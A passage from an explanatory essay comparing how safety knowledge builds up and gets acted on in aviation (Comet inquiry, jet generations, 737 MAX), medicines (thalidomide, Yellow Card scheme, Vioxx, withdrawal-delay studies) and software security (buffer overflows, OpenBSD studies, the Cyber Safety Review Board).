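The Comet inquiry had a judge, three technical assessors and the use of a national laboratory. It was also somewhat independent of the organizations whose decisions it was examining. The accident investigators, by contrast, belonged to the same ministry that had let the Comets fly again, and aircraft makers and airlines held eight of the Air Registration Board's 18 seats. At a public hearing before a judge, these organizations could each question the evidence but did not control the conclusion.

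The United States permanently separates crash investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot impose them. The Federal Aviation Administration can turn a recommendation into an order called an airworthiness directive, and an aircraft that does not comply may not fly. The separation keeps investigators from having to defend rules they wrote themselves, but it also means the regulator can take a long time to act on a correct diagnosis.

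Airliners now carry recorders that store flight data and cockpit sound in crash-resistant cases. The Comets had none, so investigators had to rely heavily on the wreckage. Investigators also study near misses, partly through confidential reports from pilots.

The Comet inquiry decided that de Havilland had followed good engineering practice for its time and did not deserve blame. The company had helped with the tank tests and accepted the finding against its own aircraft. It might have been less cooperative if the inquiry's main purpose had been to punish someone.

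### Accident rates by generation

*A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025*, published in 2026 by the European manufacturer Airbus, sorts jets into four generations. The rates below are ten-year averages. Airbus stops counting a generation once its jets make fewer than a million flights a year, so the figures for generations 1 and 2 come from late in their service, around 1981 and 2008. The figures for generations 3 and 4 are for 2025. A hull loss is an accident that leaves an aircraft destroyed or too expensive to repair.

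| Generation | In service from | Main new technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers between the pilot's controls and the wings ("fly-by-wire") | 0.04 | 0.10 |

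On these figures, generation 1 never reached a low rate, even after nearly 30 years of service, and generation 2 was still at 1.11 after more than 40 years. Much of what the industry learned seems to have reached passengers through new aircraft, as safety features did through new cars. Airlines also replaced old aircraft slowly. Generation 4 jets made 59% of flights in 2025, 37 years after the first one entered service.

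The figures do not show whether each generation began safer than the one before. Airbus starts each curve in the generation's tenth year, so a bad early period would be hard to see. The Comet losses of 1953 and 1954 are missing because the data begin in 1958.

Other things also changed between generations of aircraft. In the 1980s, airlines began training crews to work together better, which helped both old and new aircraft. The hull-loss column also makes old aircraft look worse, because an owner will scrap a cheap jet after damage that would be worth repairing on a new one.

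Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. It places the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, so its two fatal crashes do not count toward generation 4's rate. It also leaves out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators have not yet classified the accident. Generation 4 aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025, so they cannot have made many more than 210 million in ten years. At 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, that is at most eight or nine accidents. With so few, adding the three excluded crashes would raise the rate by about a third or more, though it would probably still be well below generation 3's.

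An independent estimate supports the general level of safety that Airbus reports. Arnold Barnett, a statistician who studies airline risk, calculated with a colleague in 1998 that a person could take a random flight every day for 19,000 years before the chance of dying in a crash passed one half. That is roughly a one in 10 million chance of death per flight. Airbus reports 0.39 fatal accidents per million flights for 2005, or one in about 2.6 million. The two figures are compatible because Airbus counts any accident that kills or seriously injures even one person, and most people on board may survive. But Barnett's estimate does not separate old jets from new ones, so it cannot confirm the differences between generations.

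### Could anyone have known in advance?

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) asks how regulators can approve a new jet as extremely safe before it has carried passengers. The FAA wants each critical system to fail less than once in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing alone, engineers would have to run a system for more than 114,000 years without a failure.

Instead, engineers test the parts and multiply their probabilities of failure. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a given period, two independent copies have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing. But the copies are never fully independent. Birds fly in flocks, so a flock that stops one engine may also stop the other, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft. The tests are uncertain too. Engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into running engines, and they still disagree about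 the number, type and speed of the birds. Such small doubts hardly matter for an ordinary machine, but they can make a claim of one failure in a billion hours unreliable.

Yet the predictions have mostly come true. Downer's explanation is that regulators really base them on how earlier jets performed, not on tests. They check that the new jet differs only slightly from earlier ones and assume it will be about as safe. This works because airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft for many hours, investigators study each failure closely, and manufacturers change their designs slowly. Slow change matters because the lessons tend to be very specific. What engineers learn about cracks around one kind of rivet may be useless once they change the rivet or the metal.

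Downer uses Concorde, the supersonic airliner, as an example of what happens without these conditions. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash. Boeing 737s made about 232 million flights in the same period. One crash in 50,000 flights is a rate of 20 per million, far worse than any generation in Airbus's table. But a single crash is weak evidence, because an aircraft with generation 2's rate of 1.11 per million would still have had about a 5% chance of at least one fatal accident in that many flights. Concorde was probably more dangerous than ordinary jets, but it could have been unlucky.

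Downer argues that nuclear reactors are permanently in Concorde's position. About 400 were operating in 2011, of many designs, and builders adapt even similar ones to each site. If all 400 had run for 60 years without an accident, they would have accumulated only about 210 million hours. In fact, a serious meltdown has occurred roughly every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, depending on the estimate. After an accident, experts often say that the reactor was too different from others for the accident to be much evidence about their safety. Downer points out that, by the same reasoning, a reactor's years without accidents are no better evidence about the others.

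### Does slow change explain the record?

The later jet generations are a problem for part of this argument. Generation 4 introduced fly-by-wire, a major change, along with software that stops pilots from pushing an aircraft beyond safe limits. Airbus reports that fatal accidents from loss of control in flight were 91% less frequent in generation 4 than in generation 3. Generation 3 had brought in terrain warnings and better navigation displays, and collisions with the ground by aircraft under control fell by 87% from generation 2. These figures are averages over each generation's whole life, and because there were far more flights in recent years, early trouble would barely affect them. Even so, new technology seems to have prevented most accidents of these two kinds, which refining the old designs had not done.

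Downer's answer is that manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used fly-by-wire and composite materials for decades. That is a good point, but experience helps only if it covers the conditions that matter. De Havilland had several years of experience with jet fighters before it designed the Comet, and it used well-established design methods, but it still missed how daily climbs and descents would affect a large cabin. There is also a risk of calling any innovation that worked "incremental" after the fact. Downer acknowledges that many engineers saw the move to composites as radical.

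The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that airliners could absorb new technology when manufacturers made a few changes at a time, had already seen those changes work in similar conditions, and aimed them at known causes of crashes. The rest of the aircraft stayed familiar enough for old lessons to apply.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of a 1960s airliner. Boeing gave it larger engines and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018, a faulty reading from one sensor repeatedly triggered the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

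The FAA responded within days by ordering airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and Boeing began to change the software, but the aircraft kept flying. In March 2019 the same software pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines flight leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX only after this crash.

In 1954 the authorities let the Comet fly again because they thought they had covered every plausible cause. In 2018 they had a flight recorder and, within weeks, a good idea of what had gone wrong, so the main problem was their response rather than slow discovery. While the permanent fix was unfinished, officials and Boeing relied on pilots to recognize a confusing emergency and carry out the right steps in time. Aviation had independent investigators, recorders and the power to ground a fleet, but these did not make up for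 wrongly judging that the temporary measure was good enough.

The MAX also shows a weakness in relying on similarity to older aircraft. Regulators examine a new design more closely than a light modification of an old one, but as Downer writes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, no rule can perfectly define a light modification. Someone has to judge whether a change is light, and the manufacturer saves a great deal of money if they decide it is. A few lines of software can introduce a new way for an aircraft to crash, even if it looks almost the same as the older model.

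Downer wrote that essay after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024, apparently because workers had left out its bolts. Nobody died. Downer thinks most failures caused by a jet's manufacturer come from something that tests could easily miss, whereas a missing bolt is a basic error that ordinary checks should catch. Downer therefore sees the accident as a sign that Boeing's safety culture had weakened, but warns against drawing large conclusions from so few events.

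## How long do the harms of new medicines stay hidden?

Medicine has a much larger record than boilers and airliners, whose histories rest on a small number of famous failures. Regulators have approved thousands of drugs and publish the dates on which they add warnings or order withdrawals, so researchers can measure the delay between approval and these actions for hundreds of drugs.

### Why trials miss harms

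A new drug can reach the market after trials in as few as 1,500 patients, according to the *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), an official British review. Among 1,500 patients, a reaction that affects one in 10,000 has only about a 14% chance of appearing. A company would have to test about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and a single case would not prove that the drug caused it.

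Trials are also short. MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common FDA approved drugs* reports that most of the main trials behind US approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Trials this short will not detect harm that takes a year and a half to develop.

The patients in trials often differ from the people who later take the drug. The trials of Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, largely left out people with heart disease. But *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* shows that 68.8% of older patients in Western Australia who were prescribed arthritis drugs in 2000 were also prescribed heart and circulation drugs. Doctors also use drugs in ways that nobody tested. US regulators approved cisapride for adults with night-time acid reflux, and many paediatricians then gave it to babies. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals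 for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) describes reports that 24 of these babies died.

A drug's late withdrawal does not always mean that its harm was discovered late, because trials catch some harms that regulators then accept. Lasser and her co-authors mention alosetron, which researchers had linked to bowel damage before its approval and which left the market because of the same problem.

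### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in November 1957 and promoted it as completely harmless. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Nobody had first tested it on pregnant animals, according to *The History of Thalidomide*. Such tests were already possible, since a 1954 paper on another sedative, meprobamate, described mating treated rats and examining their young. Thalidomide looked safe in mice partly because their bodies absorbed so little of it. When the British distributor's chief pharmacologist later gave mice a finely ground version in sugar solution, it was highly toxic.

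The first warnings were about nerve damage. In October 1959 a German neurologist asked Grünenthal whether the drug could harm nerves. The company replied that it knew of no such effects, although it had been receiving complaints of cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness since April. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases.

The birth defects took longer to trace. Thalidomide can stop a baby's arms and legs from developing normally if the mother takes it within a period of about two weeks early in pregnancy. A Munich gynaecologist described such a baby in 1959 and could find no similar case in the German literature. In August 1961 a paediatrician, Weicker, collected 20 cases and found thalidomide in five of the mothers' histories. The United States had no such cases, and someone had wrongly told him that the drug was widely used there, so he dismissed the connection. In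 November another paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, found the drug in two more histories and told Weicker, who rechecked his files and found 34. Lenz wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November. The drug left the German market on 27 November and the British market on 2 December.

William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had linked thalidomide to birth defects sooner. He delivered three babies with similar limb defects between 4 May and 8 June 1961, and thalidomide was the only drug recorded in their mothers' notes. His hospital stopped using it on 13 June. McBride asked a professor of pharmacology to test it on animals, but the professor thought the evidence was too weak to justify the cost. McBride's warning to the distributor's Australian staff did not reach the London office until 21 November.

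Thalidomide's harms were discovered about four years after the German launch, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug 11 days after Lenz's letter. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) puts the number of children with severe birth defects at more than 10,000.

The early studies of thalidomide missed the birth defects mainly because they did not look at babies exposed during pregnancy, rather than because the studies were small. McBride reported severe defects in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug in pregnancy, compared with about 1.5% normally. At that rate, even 20 such pregnancies would have produced about four affected babies.

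### A law and a yellow card

The United States had not approved thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the company's safety data were incomplete, and the European reports of nerve damage added to her doubts. Doctors abroad discovered the birth defects before the company had resolved those doubts, so other countries' experience helped protect American patients.

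Before 1962 an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the FDA objected. Clarke's FDA history, *50 Years*, describes how that year's Kefauver-Harris Amendment required companies to prove that a drug was safe and effective and wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Companies also had to report harmful effects promptly once the drug was on sale. Senator Estes Kefauver had called for tighter rules two years earlier, but few members of Congress had listened.

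Testing under the new law might not have revealed that thalidomide caused birth defects, but a test in pregnant animals would have had a reasonable chance of doing so, depending on the species and the testers' skill. *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes two drug researchers who argue that the usual laboratory rodents would not have revealed the defects. But within five months of the drug's withdrawal, the British distributor's pharmacologist produced shortened limbs in rabbits. In rats, the drug often killed the embryos, which reduced litter size. Other laboratories found nothing, in some cases probably because rats eat deformed pups or because the drug had broken down in solution.

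Britain relied more on monitoring drugs after their release. On 4 May 1964 Sir Derrick Dunlop, who chaired the new Committee on Safety of Drugs, asked every doctor in the country to report any condition that a drug might have caused. Doctors could report a suspicion without proof, using the yellow reply-paid cards that gave the Yellow Card Scheme its name. The government promised to keep the reports confidential and never to use them to discipline doctors or question the cost of their prescriptions.

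Doctors sent up to 100 cards a week in the first year, and the scheme collected about 500,000 reports in 40 years. These reports helped Britain identify the heart problems that led it to suspend cisapride in 2000. An official working party in the 1980s advised against taking reports from patients, but the 2004 review recommended it. The regulator, the MHRA, says members of the public now send more reports than any other group, and it puts the total above 1.3 million.

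The cards cannot show how common a reaction is, because nobody knows how many patients took the drug or how many reactions went unreported. Lasser and her colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of reactions reach the FDA's equivalent system. The MHRA explained in *FOI 2024 00080*, a reply to an information request, that reporting is heaviest in a drug's first one or two years on the market. Harms that emerge later are therefore easier to miss.

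### Three measurements of the delay

For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites and reference books for drugs withdrawn between 1950 and 2014, then looked for the earliest published report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal. Lasser and her colleagues instead followed every new ordinary prescription drug that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. They read 26 annual volumes of a standard reference book to find when each "black box" warning, the most prominent kind, first appeared. For *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed US approvals from 2001 to 2010 and counted withdrawals, new black box warnings and FDA safety announcements.

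| Study | Drugs | Later safety problems | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onakpoya and colleagues | 462 | All left the market in at least one country | 8 years from launch to first report; 6 years from first report to first withdrawal |
| Lasser and colleagues | 548 | 45 gained a boxed warning; 16 left the market | 7 years to a boxed warning or withdrawal; 2 years to withdrawal |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 | 71 had at least one safety event | 4.2 years to the first event |

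These delays only approximate the discovery and codification lags. A first report is usually only a suspicion, so eight years is too short for the discovery lag and six is too long for the codification lag. The first withdrawal came within a year of the first report for a quarter of the withdrawn drugs, but took 15 years or more for another quarter.

The share of drugs found to have safety problems depends on how long researchers follow them and which events they count. About 10% of the drugs in Lasser's study had gained a boxed warning or left the market by the end of the study, but many had been on sale for only a few years. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of one or the other within 25 years. Downing and colleagues found later safety events for 32% of drugs, but they also counted safety announcements, which made up 59 of their 123 events.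 Only three of the events were withdrawals, so a study of withdrawals alone covers a small and unusually serious share of the safety events that follow approval.

### Has the delay become shorter?

Among withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first report of harm was four years, compared with eight years for all 462 withdrawn drugs. Onakpoya and colleagues think better monitoring and reporting explain much of the improvement. They also suggest that more people may have taken the newer drugs, which would have exposed the harms sooner.

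Part of the improvement comes from how the researchers selected the drugs. A drug launched in 1965 could enter their list if its harms led to its withdrawal after nearly 50 years on the market, but one launched in 2005 had to be withdrawn within nine. The list therefore omits recent drugs whose harms take longer to appear. This can have a large effect, as the median time from launch to withdrawal was 18 years for the full list but only three for the 72 drugs that the researchers compared with a Canadian study of 1990 to 2009.

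A later American study extended the period to drugs approved up to 2009 and found that half of the boxed warnings came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years, The Hospitalist reports. Lasser's earlier figure of seven years included withdrawals, which tend to come sooner, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, some of the difference is probably because problems with old drugs had more time to appear.

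Wider use could shorten the delay even if institutions became no better at noticing harm. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a drug with 10,000 users a year will cause about one case a year, and a drug with a million users will cause about 100. None of the three studies adjusted the delays for the number of patients, so they cannot separate the effect of wider use from that of better reporting.

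Faster approval differs from the other explanations because it affects how much remains unknown when sales begin. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to speed up its reviews. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found 26.7 boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the law, compared with 21.2 before it. The researchers could not show that faster review caused the increase, and regulators may have become more willing to issue warnings.

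Downing's results make it hard to blame speed alone. Safety events were 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which lets companies sell some drugs on earlier evidence, and 1.9 times as frequent when the FDA decided close to its deadline. But drugs that passed review in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate. Perhaps the FDA could decide quickly on those drugs because the evidence was clear, but had to decide harder cases as the deadline approached.

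Accelerated approval may also bring forward the first safety action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took a safety action on 69% of them, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary label warnings, which Downing's team did not count. Only six drugs gained a boxed warning, so the figures are not good evidence that regulators now find serious harms twice as fast.

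### When the evidence is there but the drug stays on sale

Onakpoya and colleagues found that earlier reports of harm did not lead to faster withdrawals. Their figures on whether regulators became faster to respond are mixed. From 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report of harm, compared with just over half of all the withdrawals they studied. But the delay between first report and withdrawal did not shrink consistently for drugs launched after 1960.

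Regulators need some time to test a suspicion, since a patient who falls ill after taking a drug may be ill for another reason. But for 71% of the withdrawn drugs, the best evidence before withdrawal was still reports on individual patients. If regulators had usually spent the intervening years waiting for proper studies, more of these drugs should have had such studies by the time they were withdrawn.

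Even after a danger is accepted, warnings about it can take years to appear on the labels of similar drugs. Lasser and her colleagues describe three beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, that can worsen heart disease if a patient suddenly stops taking them. Timolol got a boxed warning about this in 1983, metoprolol in 1985 and atenolol in 1987. Three other beta-blockers still had no such warning when the study ended. Countries also make different decisions about the same drug. Of the 462 withdrawn drugs, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 worldwide.

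The delay between evidence of Vioxx's harm and its withdrawal is well documented. Merck began selling the drug in May 1999. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes VIGOR, a Merck trial in which 8,076 arthritis patients took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach injuries, but about 0.5% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* The FDA received these results in June 2000.

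Merck's researchers suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent about four heart attacks in five, a much larger effect than aspirin's. Only about 24 heart attacks occurred in the trial, so chance could have exaggerated the difference between the two drugs. The results were a strong reason to find out quickly whether Vioxx was dangerous, though they did not prove that it was.

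In April 2002, the Vioxx label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after another trial found more of both among patients who took it for over 18 months than among those on a placebo. The withdrawal came more than four years after the first strong signal, which had appeared about a year after launch.

Researchers disagree about how soon the evidence was good enough. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, pooled the trials of Vioxx (rofecoxib) in patients with chronic joint and muscle conditions. Vioxx patients had 2.24 times the heart attack risk of the comparison patients, according to a summary in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Tips from Other Journals*. The ratio was 2.93 against naproxen and 1.04 against a placebo. This difference seems to support Merck's explanation,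 but the placebo estimate was so imprecise that it was also compatible with a tripled risk.

A later analysis combined all the placebo-controlled trials and did find a higher risk. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* reports that the excess of heart and circulation problems reached the usual threshold for statistical significance by June 2001. The researchers had all worked as consultants for people suing Merck. They also tested the accumulating data at several dates, which raises the odds of crossing the threshold by chance. Even so, by mid-2001 the placebo trials and VIGOR both suggested a higher risk, and the naproxen explanation could not account for the placebo results. Much of the remaining delay came from slow action on existing evidence.

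### Searching patient records

Vioxx also shows why doctors' reports are a poor way to find some harms. McBride suspected thalidomide after seeing only three affected babies, because their deformities were so rare. A doctor whose arthritis patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller, since older people often have heart attacks anyway.

Researchers can find a new medicine's hidden harms by comparing the electronic health records of large numbers of patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (2026) applies two methods to British data. One compares the prescriptions of people who had a heart problem with those of similar people who did not. The other compares what each person was taking shortly before the heart problem with what they were taking earlier, so lasting differences between people, such as sex or family history,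 cannot distort the result.

An earlier study, *The Tell-Tale Heart*, found a sharp rise in hospital admissions for heart attacks within eight months of Vioxx's launch. These admissions were 18.5% higher while the drug was on sale, and they rose and fell with prescriptions for Vioxx and a related drug. Admissions for appendicitis and pneumonia did not follow the same pattern, so a general increase in hospital use probably doesn't explain the rise. But the rise looks too large for these drugs alone to have caused. If they doubled the risk, nearly a fifth of the people prone to heart attacks would have had to be taking them to produce an increase of that size.

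Researchers who study Vioxx in hindsight also know which drug and which harm to look for. A system that monitored 1,000 drugs for 100 kinds of harm would have 100,000 combinations to check. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 5,000 would trigger an alarm even if every drug were safe. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of some real harms.

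An alarm eight months after Vioxx's launch would have come only about five months before the FDA received the VIGOR results. Patient records might have saved more time in the later dispute over naproxen, because they include people who took neither Vioxx nor naproxen.

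## Why do old security flaws keep returning in software?

Software makers change their products every few weeks or months, and any change can reintroduce a mistake that programmers already understood. A medicine keeps the same chemical formula after approval, so what doctors learn about its harms applies to every later dose. Attackers also search software for flaws they can use, and when a maker fixes one, they look for another.

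### From the Morris worm to a shared list

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. Thousands of machines slowed down or stopped. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency had funded a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, called CERT, to collect reports of such incidents and share fixes. By contrast, Congress took 14 years after the Moselle explosion to pass an effective steamboat law. But CERT could only give advice, whereas steamboat inspectors could stop a boat from carrying passengers.

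For the next decade, different companies and researchers often used different names for the same flaw, which made it hard to tell whether two warnings described one problem or two. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each known flaw its own number. The list has grown much longer since then. MITRE used 39,080 CVE entries to compile one annual ranking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*.

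People who find flaws also developed a norm of telling the maker privately, allowing time for a fix (a "patch"), and then publishing. Shi, Zou and colleagues found in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* that for most flaws in the Firefox browser and in OpenBSD, a free operating system, the patch and the public description came out together. This measures the delay only from publication, and a maker may have known about the flaw for months by then. Comparing it with the years regulators took to add drug warnings may therefore make software makers look quicker than they were.

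### Fifty years of buffer overflows

A buffer overflow occurs when a program puts more data into a section of memory than the section can hold, so the extra data overwrites whatever is next to it. A study for the US Air Force described the problem in 1972. The Morris worm used a buffer overflow in 1988, and programmers still write code with the same flaw.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, the newest official ranking, ranks types of weakness by how often they occur and how severe the resulting flaws are. Three of its entries are kinds of buffer overflow, and a fourth, "out-of-bounds write", is a broader category that includes many buffer overflows.

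| Weakness | Rank in 2025 | Rank the year before | Flaws known to have been exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Classic buffer overflow | 11 | None | 0 |
| Stack-based buffer overflow | 14 | None | 4 |
| Heap-based buffer overflow | 16 | None | 6 |

The three new entries have no previous ranks, although MITRE gives these even for weaknesses that were outside the top 25. This suggests that MITRE did not count these types of buffer overflow separately before, so the new entries probably do not mean that buffer overflows suddenly became more common.

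Buffer overflows were therefore discovered quickly, but more than 50 years later the remedy is still far from universal. A lack of information cannot explain this, because MITRE's public catalogue lists 956 weaknesses (*News & Events*, 2026) and includes advice on preventing them.

One reason is the choice of programming language. In C and C++, programmers have to check that data will fit in the memory set aside for it, and missing one check in millions of lines can create a flaw. Many other languages check automatically. OpenBSD is written in C and C++, as is most of Firefox, and Shi and colleagues blame these languages for the memory errors found in both. Among the Firefox flaws they could classify, buffer overflows were three times as common as the next most common type.

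Moving to a safer language usually means rewriting code that already works. That costs money and can introduce new mistakes, and automatic checks can slow a program down. Much old code therefore stays in use. A carmaker can fit a new safety feature to every new model, but a new version of a program usually contains most of the previous version's code.

The people who could prevent these flaws also bear only part of the damage from leaving them in. A company that spends an extra year making its program safer pays for the work and may lose customers to a faster competitor, but if it skips that work, much of the damage from an attack falls on its customers. Buyers can easily compare prices and features but have trouble judging how many hidden flaws a program contains.

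### Does software become safer with age?

In 2006 Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested whether years of attention had made OpenBSD more secure. They collected 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, starting with the May 1998 release, and searched earlier versions of the code to find when each flaw first appeared.

Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the 1998 version. Lines unchanged since 1998 also made up 61% of the final version, so the old code was not obviously worse than the new.

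OpenBSD's old code did seem to become safer. People reported 58 of its flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by the end, which implies that roughly 40 were still hidden. But progress was slow. Finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years, counting only from May 1998, and some must have been older than that because OpenBSD had inherited much of its code from an earlier system.

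Reports could also have fallen because people were not searching as hard. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people examined the code or for how long, so they could not adjust for effort. The same problem affected the count of airbag deaths, which rose after a more thorough search.

New code showed no clear improvement. The 1998 version had 5.8 flaws per million lines reported within four years of its release. For the seven later versions that were old enough to compare, the rate for newly added or changed code ranged from zero to 21.4. Together, those seven had about 6.2 flaws per million lines, slightly more than the 1998 version. The true figure is probably higher, because the count of "new" lines included old files that developers had only renamed. But the version with the highest rate had added encryption software, which probably attracted extra scrutiny.

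Rescorla had reached a gloomier conclusion about old code in an earlier study, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*. He found no convincing decline in the rate at which people found flaws in three of the four operating systems he examined, and he could not rule out that this rate stayed constant for years in a given program. If so, the effort spent on finding and fixing flaws might be doing little to improve security.

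Ozment and Schechter had better data on when each flaw was introduced, which is a good reason to trust their result for OpenBSD. But they chose OpenBSD because its developers were known for taking security seriously. Both studies could be right if a program improves with age only if people keep working on its old code.

Shi and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 flaws. Known flaws per line of code in the whole system fell with almost every version, but the rate in newly written code rose and fell without a clear trend. Firefox showed much the same pattern over nine years. The researchers conclude that both programs became more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

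They also found that the median time from introduction to patch for buffer overflows in OpenBSD fell from 1,073 days for those introduced before 2011 to 603 days for those introduced later. This may overstate the improvement because, as with the withdrawn drugs, the data are missing the recent cases that take longest to come to light. The sample is also tiny, since the study's list of flaw types includes only 13 buffer overflows in OpenBSD.

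These results fit what happened with airliners, where lessons lasted because manufacturers kept most of a proven design. Developers can gradually remove the flaws from code that they otherwise leave mostly unchanged. When they write new code, they can easily repeat an old mistake, and they may also create a kind of flaw that nobody has seen before.

### A crash investigator for software

The US government tried to copy aviation's method of learning from accidents. In May 2021 President Joe Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in February 2022. Barnabi notes in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that its model was the National Transportation Safety Board. The board's 20 members came from government and private companies. They investigated major incidents and recommended changes, but could not order anyone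 to make them.

Biden had told the board to begin by reviewing the SolarWinds attack, in which foreign spies used an American company's software to get into government agencies. The board never reviewed it, and ProPublica reports that experts still don't know why. The spies had also used a flaw in a Microsoft product, so a review might have drawn attention to Microsoft's security before Chinese hackers broke into the company's systems in 2023.

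The board completed three reviews, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. They covered a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, the hacker group Lapsus$, and the 2023 attack on Microsoft. In the third, the board concluded that the break-in had been preventable and criticized Microsoft's security culture, according to Lawfare. This finding is useful because it concerns how a company makes decisions, which a list of individual flaws would not reveal.

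In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had just begun to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that broke into American telephone networks, and it never finished the review. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes a memo that gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". The administration kept the order that created the board but had appointed no new members when Lawfare described the board's status.

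The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, is more secure because Congress established it by law as an independent agency, so a president cannot abolish it with a memo. The cyber board existed by presidential order and relied for staff and money on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose own work could be relevant to an investigation. The board's three reviews are too few to show whether it was making software safer.

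### Waiting for a reporting rule

Even an active review board would see only some incidents, because most American companies do not have to report them to CISA. Congress passed a law in 2022 to change this for critical infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications. Companies covered by the law will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24.

These duties cannot begin until CISA issues a detailed rule. The agency published a draft in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. In July 2026, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported a new target of September, which CISA also missed. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*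 (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

Part of the delay came from a dispute over the rule's scope. Many comments on the draft asked CISA to cover fewer companies or incidents, reduce the paperwork and match other federal reporting rules. Four years is not unusual for an American safety rule, since workplace standards took more than seven on average. But it is a long time in software. OpenBSD releases a new version about every six months, or about eight in four years.

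### Faster discovery and slower repair

AI tools have made flaws easier to find, but installing the patches still takes work. One researcher can find a flaw for everybody, while each organisation that uses the program has to check that the patch won't break anything else and then install it on its own computers. If it installs the patch too quickly, its systems may fail, but if it waits too long, an attacker may use the flaw first.

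Suppose a bank can safely test and install 100 patches a month. If software makers release 80 a month, the bank keeps up. If AI tools help the makers find and fix more flaws, and they release 200 a month, the bank's backlog grows by 100 patches every month. The shorter discovery lag has then made the adoption lag longer. The bank could catch up by skipping some of the tests, but it would have more failures.

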